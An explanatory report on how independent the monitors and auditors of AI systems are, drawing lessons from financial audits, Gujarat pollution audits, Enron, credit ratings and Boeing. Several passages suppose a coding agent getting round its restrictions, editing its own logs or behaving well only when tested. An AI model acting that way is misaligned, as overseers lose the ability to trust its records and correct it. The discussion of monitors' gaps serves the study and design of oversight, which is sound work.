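# The independence of those who monitor and audit AI systems

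## What does it mean for a monitor or an auditor to be independent?

Companies that build advanced AI systems restrict and monitor what those systems do, because a capable system may act against its instructions. A team inside the company, an outside organisation or another AI system then has to check that the monitoring works. People who rely on that check will want to know whether anything kept the checker from investigating properly or reporting problems. Financial auditing has well-developed terms for this problem, and much of the writing on AI auditing borrows them.

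Suppose a company (the developer) builds a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and repairs software with little human help, and lets its engineers use it on the company's code. The agent is a controlled system because it may edit most files but may not change security settings or send anything outside the company. A program logs every command the agent runs. A monitor reads the log as it grows and raises an alarm if the agent tries, for instance, to upload a file to the public internet. Six months later, an auditor reviews the logs, the alarms and the company's written safety policy, and reports whether the company followed the policy. Customers, insurers, investors and regulators read the report but can't see the logs.

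The monitoring part of this example already exists. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI ran a monitor over its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of recorded runs. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many because the company's testers had deliberately provoked the behaviour, and no real conversation reached the highest severity. The alerts went to two teams inside OpenAI.

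ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audits, divides the roles more finely. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the AI audit firm BABL AI, lists five roles, including the party responsible for the thing being examined, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work and the practitioner who carries it out. With the coding agent, the developer fills three of these roles, as the standard permits. It owns the agent, measures the agent's behaviour with its own monitor, and hires the auditor.

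### Monitoring, evaluation and audit

A monitor watches the agent as it works and raises alarms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that run them. For example, an evaluator might give the coding agent two hundred staged tasks and count how often it switches off the logging.

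What such a count proves depends on what the evaluator set out to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends defining that precisely and in advance, because the definition limits the claims that the results can support. For example, a test of whether the agent *can* switch off the logging is weak evidence of whether it *would* do so on an ordinary working day.

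An audit ends in a conclusion that other people can lean on. For Brundage and colleagues it is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, in order to assure others that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The auditor of the coding agent can use the monitor's alarms and the evaluator's counts as evidence, but has to judge them against something, here the safety policy. (The same authors also write of "continuous monitoring", by which they mean watching for changes that would make an old audit conclusion stale, such as a new model behind the same agent. That is a different job from catching the agent in the act.)

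The auditor therefore has an audience that the monitor lacks. A security team can act on an alarm without caring much who employs the person who raised it, but an insurer reading an audit report has little else to rely on. The US Supreme Court held that a financial auditor's duty to the public outranks any employment relationship and demands "total independence from the client at all times". The passage appears in *Accounting's Big Lie*, an attack on the profession by the US watchdog group POGO.

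### Independence of mind and in appearance

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind means the auditor can reach a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding facts so significant that a "reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered. This imagined third party need not be an accountant but must know enough to follow the matter, and weighs everything the auditor knew, or could reasonably have known, at the time.

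The International Federation of Accountants' *Exploring the IESBA Code* explains that independence of mind "is not enough", because an impartial observer must also be able to see the auditor as independent. Nobody outside can inspect a state of mind. If the auditor's sister runs the coding-agent team, the auditor may still write a scrupulous report, but the insurer can't tell it from a lenient one. Conversely, an auditor with no shares, relatives or past at the company may look independent but privately hope for a job there.

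IESBA sorts the things that can go wrong into five threats, which carry over to the coding agent without much strain:

- Self-interest, where a financial or other interest sways the checker. The auditor owns shares in the developer, and the shares will fall if the report says that the agent leaked customer code.
- Self-review, where the checker has to assess work that it or a colleague did earlier. The engineer who wrote the monitor's alarm rules now audits whether the rules catch enough. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, described the whole industry's standard practice this way in a talk covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".
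- Advocacy, where the checker has promoted the client's position so far that its objectivity suffers. An audit firm tells legislators on the developer's behalf that the agent's controls are sufficient, and a few months later accepts the job of finding out.
- Familiarity, where a long or close relationship makes the checker too accepting. A reviewer has read alerts beside the same engineers for two years, and when they say "known false alarm" no longer opens the log.
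- Intimidation, where real or perceived pressure deters the checker. A manager lets the monitoring team know that one more alarm will delay the release and that everyone will remember whose alarm it was.

One circumstance can create several of these threats at once. IESBA requires an auditor who identifies a threat to reduce it to a level that the reasonable and informed third party would accept. The auditor can do so by removing the circumstance, applying a safeguard or turning down the work. Under this standard, an accountant can count as independent even if some threat remains.

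The same code warns about automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output even when there is reason to doubt it. An auditor with no ties to the developer can still have this bias. They might read "no severe alerts in six months" on the monitor's dashboard and never sample the logs to see what the monitor let through.

### Finding a breach and reporting it

An auditor can be entirely free and still useless, if it never finds anything. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo put both requirements into one definition in 1981, which Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote from her paper. Audit quality, on her account, is the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. By the ordinary rule for joint probabilities:

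quality = (chance of finding a breach) × (chance of reporting a breach, once found)

For the coding agent, a breach might be a week in which the agent got round its restrictions and nobody acted on the alarm. Suppose, with purely illustrative figures, that an insider who knows the system and can open every log finds 90% of such breaches but reports only half of those it finds. Its quality, meaning the share of breaches it both finds and reports, is 0.90 × 0.50 = 45%. An outsider with less access finds 60% and reports 95% of those, so its quality is 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%. The outsider does better even though it finds a third fewer breaches. To match the outsider, the insider would have to report about 63% of the breaches it finds.

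The two checkers also fail in different ways. Out of 100 breaches, the insider misses 10 and finds another 45 without reporting them, while the outsider misses 40 and finds 3 without reporting them. Someone in the company at least knows about the insider's 45 unreported breaches and may fix them. DeAngelo's measure leaves out this possible benefit because it includes only breaches disclosed to the report's reader.

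A clean report should reduce suspicion less than many readers would guess. Simunic and Stein treat an audit as evidence that a reader uses to revise an estimate of how likely the accounts are to contain a serious error, and the same arithmetic works here. If the insurer starts with a 20% suspicion that a breach occurred, and neither checker ever raises a false alarm, a clean report from the insider should lower that suspicion to about 12%, and one from the outsider should lower it to about 10%.

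Access mainly affects how likely an auditor is to find a breach. An outsider who can only send prompts to the agent and read its replies can't see the commands the agent ran in the company's repository. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have much more access where the claims under audit require it: the model's internal computations, a version without safety guardrails (to learn the worst case if the guardrails fail), incident reports, decision logs, meeting notes and interviews with staff.

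Dependence mostly affects the chance that a checker reports a breach it has found. If the developer controls something the checker may lose by reporting, the checker has a reason to soften the finding or leave it out. But the developer also controls the access that helps the checker find breaches. Suppose the outsider negotiates access to the logs and now finds 85% of breaches, but fear of losing that access means it reports only 70% of those it finds. It then reports 59.5% of all breaches, barely more than the 57% it reported without access. If it reported only 65% of those it finds, it would do worse than before. In practice, the chances of finding and reporting a breach are also linked, since an auditor who would rather not report a breach can avoid looking for it.

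### How a checker comes to depend on the checked

A developer can control, or share with its monitor or auditor, roughly seven things: appointment, money, access, tools, publication, careers and blind spots.

An auditor's independence can be compromised as early as its appointment. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing regimes across nine industry cases. It defines independence as the absence of conflicts of interest, such as those that arise when the auditee chooses or pays the auditor. It distinguishes public bodies, auditors appointed by a public body, auditors selected by the company, and internal auditors. The desire to be reappointed gives publicly appointed auditors a reason to do good work and company-selected auditors a reason to be lenient. These types are idealised, and Stein and colleagues concede that many publicly appointed auditors currently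 have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also sell consulting.

The best-known form of dependence is financial and arises when the audited organization pays the auditor, an arrangement called auditee-pays. Brundage and colleagues point out that even when the fee is the same whatever the auditor concludes, the auditor may still believe that future work depends on a favourable finding. In DeAngelo's account, learning a new client's books is expensive, so auditors competing for the job bid below cost in the first year and earn the money back later, when the work costs them less. From then on, the client can threaten to leave and take those later profits away.

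She also argued that an auditor with many clients has an incentive to stay independent, because it could lose all of them if one act of leniency came to light. Large firms should therefore be more independent than small ones. Simunic and Stein were not convinced. In 1986 nobody had yet demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing, and they found her link between an auditor's size and its chance of *discovering* a breach very vague. Even if her argument holds for accountants, it requires many clients, and only a few companies build the most advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors in this field could keep each client's share of their annual fees below 10% or 15%, the warning thresholds used in other fields.

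An auditor's dependence on the developer for access and tools is harder to see from outside. Developers usually grant access to non-public material through one-off contracts whose terms rarely become public. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects outside evaluators to often be short of resources, and notes that an AI model often does the grading in automated tests. An auditor with half a million log entries and a small budget may well borrow the developer's log viewer and computing power, and use the developer's model as a grader. The auditor will then miss whatever that model misses, unless it compares a representative sample of the grades with human judgment, as the network recommends. Brundage and colleagues want auditees to provide technical support for auditing tools. This support could help auditors find more, but it could also delay the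 audit if the developer is slow to provide it.

Publication affects who learns of a finding. Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on their non-public information. Some hold a redaction right, the contractual right to remove information from the evaluator's published report. An auditor may tell the developer's board in full about a week of ignored alarms while the insurer reads a version without that page, so the chance of the problem being reported to the insurer is zero.

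Auditors' careers can affect their independence because the pool of experts is small. Many of the people competent to audit a coding agent hold equity in one of the leading AI companies, and they may be unable to sell it quickly because many of those companies are private. Others used to work at one of these companies or would like to.

Blind spots differ from the other items on the list because they involve neither interest nor pressure. A checker who trained in the same places as the builders and worries about the same kinds of attack will tend to miss what they missed, and two AI models can also share mistakes (correlated errors). Even an honest checker is then less likely to find problems. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, lists "robust methodological independence" among the things that outside assessments may add. A fresh method remedies shared blind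 spots, but it doesn't change who pays the assessor, grants access or edits the report. An assessor can therefore have full methodological independence but very little independence in the accountants' sense.

### Independent of whom

Calling a monitor or auditor independent means little without saying whom it is independent from. Suppose a developer builds its monitor on a different model from the coding agent, gives the agent no way to communicate with it, and employs the reviewers itself. That monitor may be independent of the agent, but it still depends on the developer, whose managers can raise the alarm threshold the week before a launch. If instead an outside firm watches the logs with a copy of the agent's own model, the managers no longer control the threshold, but the monitor may share the agent's blind spots.

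Companies sometimes call their internal audit teams independent. These teams can have some operational independence from the people who build the product, but they have none from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit on its own too weak to provide credible assurance. They also want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. A government inspector, for example, can be wholly independent of the developer and still answer to a minister who wants the product to succeed.

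The auditor of the coding agent also has to consider its independence from the agent itself. The auditor's main evidence is the logs. If the agent's permissions let it edit or delete log entries, the auditor depends on the agent it is auditing for nearly all its information, even if it has no financial or personal tie to the developer.

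## What does the record of other industries show about checkers who depend on the checked?

An auditor may soften its findings to keep a client, but outsiders can rarely prove it because they don't know what an honest report would have contained. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and two other economists (2013) measured this softening in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They had a second team measure the same pollution at the same factories soon after the auditors did, and compared the readings.

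### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in Gujarat have had to send a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled air and waste water, and wrote a report with recommendations. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

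Audit prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

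The experiment ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and took in all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A lottery left 240 of them under the old system and put 233 under a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the sampling and a modest profit.
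- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

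Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors or giving the results to the regulator. These visits tested how honestly auditors reported in ordinary audits.

The clearest case is dust in boiler smoke, which the law limited to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the back-checks found 59% over it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the back-checks. The auditors' readings clustered where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean, whereas careless measurement would have scattered them on both sides of the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

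Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. But 39% of the auditors' dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had. This is evidence against the explanation that better auditors simply volunteered for the better-paid work. A firm's honesty apparently depended on who had hired it and who might check its work.

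About six months after the last audits, plants in the new group were also polluting less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, reports a 28% fall. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the old group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reason to think the extreme readings were real.

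Truthful reports led only the worst polluters to clean up, because those were the plants the regulator was likely to act against. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

Every plant in the treatment group got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show which ones were responsible for the results. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected some to fail alone. If auditors are paid more but nobody checks their readings, they can take the extra money without reporting more accurately. If their readings are checked but plants still choose their auditors, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. Assigning auditors at random does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples.

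Two patterns give some clues about the effects of the individual parts. Reported pollution in the new group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they now expected checks there too. Neither pattern comes from a randomised comparison, so both are weaker evidence than the main result. The Gujarat experiment did not show that changing who pays the auditor is enough on its own.

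Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives officials and auditors no say in who audits whom. India's national rules of 2025 are less clear. According to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), they bar auditors from having financial or other ties to the companies they audit, but leave payment to later guidelines and still let companies hire auditors. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that projects will be assigned to auditors at random. The two accounts seem to conflict unless random assignment covers only some audits. Enforcement may be the larger problem, since 5,671 of the state pollution boards' 11,562 posts were vacant.

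### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Gujarat's auditors earned a few hundred dollars per report. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, earned $52 million in 2000 from Enron, a US energy company. The Globalist's *Enron Engulfs America* notes that $27 million of this was for consulting and that Enron was Andersen's second-largest US client.

Andersen knew that Enron was a risky client. At a meeting in February 2001, its staff discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, who was also making money from partnerships that traded with Enron. Fox News reported that Andersen still kept the client, after estimating that fees could reach $100 million a year and concluding that it could manage the risks.

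The Raptor deals show what Andersen accepted. Enron wanted to avoid reporting losses on volatile investments it owned, so it set up four entities that promised to cover those losses, as an insurer would. But the entities' ability to pay depended largely on Enron's own shares and contracts to buy them. When the investments and the share price fell together, the entities could not cover the losses. Andersen agreed to the accounting, which kept almost $1 billion of losses off Enron's income statement in about a year. When the deals began to fail, Andersen helped Enron rearrange them, and was then auditing work it had helped to design. Andersen changed its view of the accounting in September 2001. Enron recorded a $710 million charge and cut shareholder equity by $1.2 billion in October, and filed for bankruptcy in December.

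The consulting fees did not necessarily cause the leniency. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that there was too little information to say whether the fees had swayed Andersen. He also described the pressure on any auditor paid by its client: "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client." Even without the consulting work, Andersen would have had about $25 million a year in audit fees to lose.

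The U.S. Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A summary by the software company SailPoint covers its rules on partner rotation and on auditors who take jobs with a client. Each of the Act's main independence rules removes one tie between auditor and client but leaves another in place.

| Rule | Tie it cuts | Tie it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors may not sell audit clients certain services, such as bookkeeping or the design of financial systems | Income from those services, and the need to audit one's own work | The audit fee |
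| The lead and reviewing partners must leave the audit every five years | Long personal relationships | The firm's interest in keeping the client |
| A firm may not audit a company if a top executive worked on that audit for the firm within the past year | An auditor's direct move into a senior finance job | Moves after a year, or into lesser jobs |
| A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor | Management's direct power to dismiss the auditor | Payment by the company |
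| A public board inspects and disciplines audit firms | The profession's control over its own discipline | The client's choice of auditor |

Enron gives a reason to doubt that a committee of independent directors is enough to protect an auditor who brings bad news. The committee protects the auditor only if its members want to hear the news. Enron's board had approved the arrangement with Fastow and knew that about $27 billion of the company's $60 billion in assets were off the books.

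The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is more carefully protected from the audit firms it supervises. Its budget comes from a compulsory annual fee on listed companies, so it doesn't have to win clients. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, approves its budget and rules, can change its penalties and can remove its members. Money from the board's fines goes to scholarships for accounting students, so the board can't fund itself by fining more firms. Congress thus gave the board something like Gujarat's central fund, while companies continued to hire and pay their own auditors.

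The Andersen case also tests DeAngelo's argument that a large firm protects its independence because it could lose every client over one scandal. Andersen's clients did leave after Enron, but the threat of losing them had not deterred the firm. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, argues that this threat has since weakened. Scholl points out that governments now avoid destroying large accounting firms because so few remain, and that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000.

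### Credit ratings and shopping for an opinion

A company that can choose among several auditors can get a favorable audit without corrupting any of them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. In Scholl's account, a bank that expected less than the top grade from one agency took the bundle to a more compliant competitor. An agency that insisted on accuracy would have lost business immediately, while the financial damage from inaccurate ratings came years later and fell mostly on other people.

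Scholl's article is an opinion piece, but two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support the general picture. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, at one rating agency, the surveillance team judged bundled debt more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

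Shopping for an auditor can mislead people even when every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor wrongly passes an unsafe AI system 20% of the time, independently of the others. A developer that can try three auditors and show only the best result will get a pass about 49% of the time, because the chance that all three reject the system is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. With five auditors, the chance of a pass rises to 67%.

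A pass is also less reliable when developers can quietly try several auditors. In a hypothetical group of 100 systems, 20 are unsafe, and each auditor passes every safe system but has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe one. If each system gets a single auditor, 84 pass and 4 of those are unsafe, or about 5%. If each developer may quietly try three, about 90 pass and 10 of those are unsafe, or about 11%. To bring an unsafe system's chance of a pass back down to 20%, each of the three auditors would have to cut its error rate from 20% to about 7%.

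The benefit of shopping for an auditor depends heavily on auditors making independent mistakes. If they all ran the same test and missed the same systems, the developer's chance of a pass would stay at 20% after a second or third attempt. Shopping helps the developer most where honest auditors often disagree. It also depends on keeping rejections secret. Auditors in this example never reject a safe system, so a single published rejection would show that the system is unsafe.

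Shopping also changes the auditors, because those that reject more systems lose work to those that reject fewer. The average error rate may therefore rise over time. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to be paid up front, which weakens the link between a fee and a favourable grade. A bank can still take its next bundle to another agency. Random assignment would prevent that, but Scholl objects that it would also end the competition that is supposed to make private AI auditors improve their methods. The objection has some force while the methods are poor, though auditors could still compete for a place on the list a regulator draws from.

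### Boeing's in-house certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets qualified employees of an aircraft maker check designs and approve some of them on the agency's behalf. At Boeing, these employees do not need to win clients, but the company pays them and decides their promotions.

The FAA's delegation of authority to Boeing employees came under scrutiny after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from one sensor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee, describes a 2012 simulator session in which the software activated by mistake. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Under official guidance,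 pilots were expected to respond within four seconds. Boeing employees who held FAA authority knew of the test, but the committee's staff found no sign that any of them had told the FAA.

The same report described an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the certifiers who answered perceived undue pressure and about 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show how many approvals the pressure changed, but it does show that some employees felt pressure from their employer even though they held a title from the regulator.

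A serious argument for delegation is that the manufacturer employs most of the engineers who understand a new aircraft, and the FAA could not easily hire their equals. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in March 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept the system in its reform of December 2020, but gave the FAA approval over the people who act on its behalf and prohibited managers from interfering with their work.

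### Examiners inside banks

Checkers can lack independence even when the companies they check don't pay them. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (New York Fed), which supervises some of the largest US banks, stationed teams of its own examiners inside them. The examiners had extensive access, and the Fed paid their salaries.

After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervision had missed so much. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described excessive deference to the banks, with examiners who were slow to look for problems and did not follow up forcefully on those they found. Beim also blamed the Fed's culture, in which staff feared contradicting their superiors and the search for consensus weakened their conclusions.

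Familiarity may explain part of the deference. An examiner who works inside a bank for years gets most of their information from the bank's staff, who answer questions faster when they are on friendly terms with the examiner. Staying on good terms therefore helps the examiner find problems but makes it harder to report them. Much the same worry applies to the outside evaluators whom AI companies began to host in 2026.

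Beim's report drew on interviews within one institution and had no comparison group of examiners who worked elsewhere, so it can't show how much working inside the bank mattered. A later dispute offers similar evidence but is also hard to judge. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011, said her superiors pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy and then dismissed her. Her secret recordings, which ProPublica and *This American Life* made public in 2014, captured supervisors treating the bank with great caution. The New York Fed said it had dismissed her for her performance, and a court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds.

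### Bias without bad faith

Some of the false readings in Gujarat were probably fabricated. Accountants and safety reviewers more often have to make judgment calls, and laboratory studies suggest that a conflict of interest can bias those calls without the person noticing.

In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked people to value a company on behalf of either its buyer or its seller. Those on the seller's side gave higher values. The difference persisted when the researchers then asked participants for private estimates and rewarded accuracy, which suggests that they believed their own slanted valuations.

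An older experiment suggests that bias arises while people read the evidence. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people read the file of a real injury lawsuit and negotiate a settlement, with delay costing both sides money. Of the pairs who learned which side they were on before reading the file, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned it afterwards. People who already had a side apparently read the same file as favouring them.

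These were short exercises, mostly with students, whereas training, colleagues and legal liability restrain experienced auditors. Bazerman and his co-authors nonetheless concluded in earlier work, as Duflo and colleagues summarise it, that auditors deep in their clients' interests find impartiality psychologically impossible. In Gujarat, however, auditors became much more accurate once their incentives changed, though the new system also cut their tie to the client, and they were measuring things that a second team could measure again.

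If the bias is unconscious, some familiar remedies should work badly. A code of ethics requires people to resist an influence they don't think they are under. Threatening punishment for false reports does little to deter someone who believes the report is true. Keeping the auditor from having a side is more promising, and so is giving the evidence to a second reader who doesn't know who commissioned the work.

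### Mixed results from rotation and consulting bans

Gujarat's old system already required plants to rotate auditors, but auditors still often passed plants that should have failed. Each plant chose its next auditor, so the new firm had as much reason to please the plant as the last one did.

Studies of financial auditing have found mixed results from rotating auditors. A new auditor may notice what the last one missed, but doesn't know the client as well. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's relationship with a company, and found no evidence that it was more likely after a long tenure. That counts against forcing companies to change audit firms often. Changing only the partner who leads the audit lets the firm keep its knowledge of the client. In China, Lennox, Wu and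 Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors made more corrections to clients' accounts in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner has a reason to correct errors before a successor reads the files.

The evidence for banning auditors from consulting for the companies they audit is also mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found that companies which bought more of these services from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their profits. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress and found no evidence that higher consulting fees made auditors less willing to warn that a company might fail. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) examined companies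 that later had to correct their accounts. Fees for designing financial systems, a service Congress had just banned auditors from selling to these clients, showed no reliable connection with corrections, and companies that paid their auditors more for tax advice had fewer corrections.

None of these studies assigned fees or auditors at random. Companies with complicated finances may buy more advice and also make more mistakes, while an auditor who advises on tax may learn things that help the audit. The weak results therefore don't prove that consulting is harmless. But they do suggest that the ban helped less than the Enron scandal implied it would, as we would expect if the audit fee alone is enough to make an auditor reluctant to upset its client.

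### Where the comparison with AI fails

Everyone in Gujarat agreed on what a correct reading was. The law set a limit of 150 milligrams, auditors and back-checkers used the same technology and procedures, and a second measurement ten days later could expose a false first one. Financial auditing relies on more judgment, but it has a body of accounting principles, so an auditor who passes bad accounts is breaking a rule. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the SEC recognise a private standard-setter's principles as "generally accepted" if, among other conditions, most of the standard-setter's trustees have had no tie to an audit firm for two years.

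AI evaluation has no equivalent yet. Brundage and colleagues call the standards for outside assessment nascent, and they want auditors to be able to set their own measures instead of only confirming the ones a company has picked. Two honest evaluators might reach opposite conclusions about the same coding agent because they used different tasks and different amounts of effort. When results can vary this way, a developer gains most from trying several evaluators. A lenient auditor is also hardest to catch, because a back-check that disagrees may only have used a different test.

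AI systems also change faster than factories, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become outdated within days or weeks. A back-checker would need the exact version the auditor tested, with the same settings and permissions, and usually only the developer can supply that.

Another obstacle is that a handful of developers build the most capable AI systems and few organisations can examine them, whereas Gujarat's lottery had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must first invest in learning the client's books, as would surely be the case with a frontier AI developer. Several proposals for AI still borrow measures from these industries, including pooled payment and a public board to oversee the auditors. Those measures would remove a reason to go easy on the developer, but they could not determine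 how much testing is enough or what result should count as a failure.

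## How independent can a developer's own monitoring and audit teams be?

Employees who check the AI systems their company builds are in much the same position as Boeing's in-house certifiers. Their independence depends on what else they do and whom they report to, and large companies in other industries have a standard way of arranging these duties and reporting lines.

### The three lines model

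The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, publishes a framework called the three lines model. It starts from a difficulty that most boards of directors have. Directors answer to the owners for how a company handles risk, but they may meet only a few times a year and have other jobs, so most of what they know comes from the executives they are supposed to supervise. The IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, a guide to the 2020 version, sorts the company's work into three roles:

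- The first line makes and delivers the product, and manages the risks that come with it.
- The second line specialises in some kind of risk, such as security or legal compliance. It helps the first line, monitors it and challenges it.
- The third line is internal audit. It examines whether the first two lines are managing risk well, and reports to the board.

Only internal audit is outside management. A chief risk officer may gain some independence by reporting directly to the board, but the IIA holds that anyone who designs controls, sets limits or writes policy is doing management's work and so, as a matter of logic, cannot be independent of management. If internal auditors take on second-line tasks, someone else has to check those tasks.

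The IIA issued a new version of its statement of position on the Three Lines Model in July 2026. The IIA's *Statements of Position* page describes boards as the main audience and reaffirms that a head of internal audit who takes on second-line duties needs safeguards. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the core structure is unchanged and that internal auditors may advise as long as they make no management decisions.

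At the company that built the coding agent, the roles might look like this:

| Team | Work on the coding agent | Line | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model builders | Train the agent and choose its permissions | First | Head of research |
| Monitoring team | Runs the program that reads the logs, and handles alarms | Second | Head of security |
| Safety team | Tests the agent for dangerous behaviour and advises on its release | Second | A senior executive |
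| Internal audit | Checks whether the monitoring, the tests and the release decisions follow company policy | Third | The board's audit committee |

Real teams rarely fit neatly into one line, and the IIA allows companies to blend the first two. A monitoring team that designs the monitor, sets its alarm threshold and decides which alarms matter does much of management's work, even if its members think of themselves as overseers.

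That team reviews its own work when it also measures how well its monitor performs. Suppose it writes alarm rules for the kinds of misbehaviour it has thought of, then stages 200 attempts of the same kinds. The monitor (which may itself be an AI model) catches 190, so the team reports a catch rate of 95%. But if only 60% of the agent's real attempts would be of those kinds, and the monitor catches just 20% of the others, its true catch rate is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20% = 65%. The team reported too high a rate without cheating, because its test had the same gaps as its monitor.

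The safety team could find some of those gaps by staging its own attempts without first seeing the alarm rules. That would remove most of the self-review, but both teams would still work for the same executives, who could withhold a bad result. Without repeating the test, internal audit could ask who wrote the attempts, whether anyone dropped awkward cases before calculating the 95%, and whether the board ever saw the lower figure.

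### The case for internal audit at AI companies

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies the model to companies that build the most advanced AI. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses "internal audit" in the IIA's strict sense. A team that tests AI models inside the company qualifies only if it is separate from senior management and reports to the board. Judging by public information, none of the leading developers seemed to have such a function when he revised the article in 2024.

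He mainly argues that a developer's tests can mislead its own leaders. The company may never test for a certain dangerous capability. Laboratory results may be a poor guide to behaviour in the real world, and a test that looks only at a model's behaviour would fail if the model learned to behave well when tested. The people who run the tests during training are often also building the model, so they have reasons to play down a worrying result. Internal auditors could examine how the company chose its tests, sit in when staff discuss the results, and challenge convenient interpretations.

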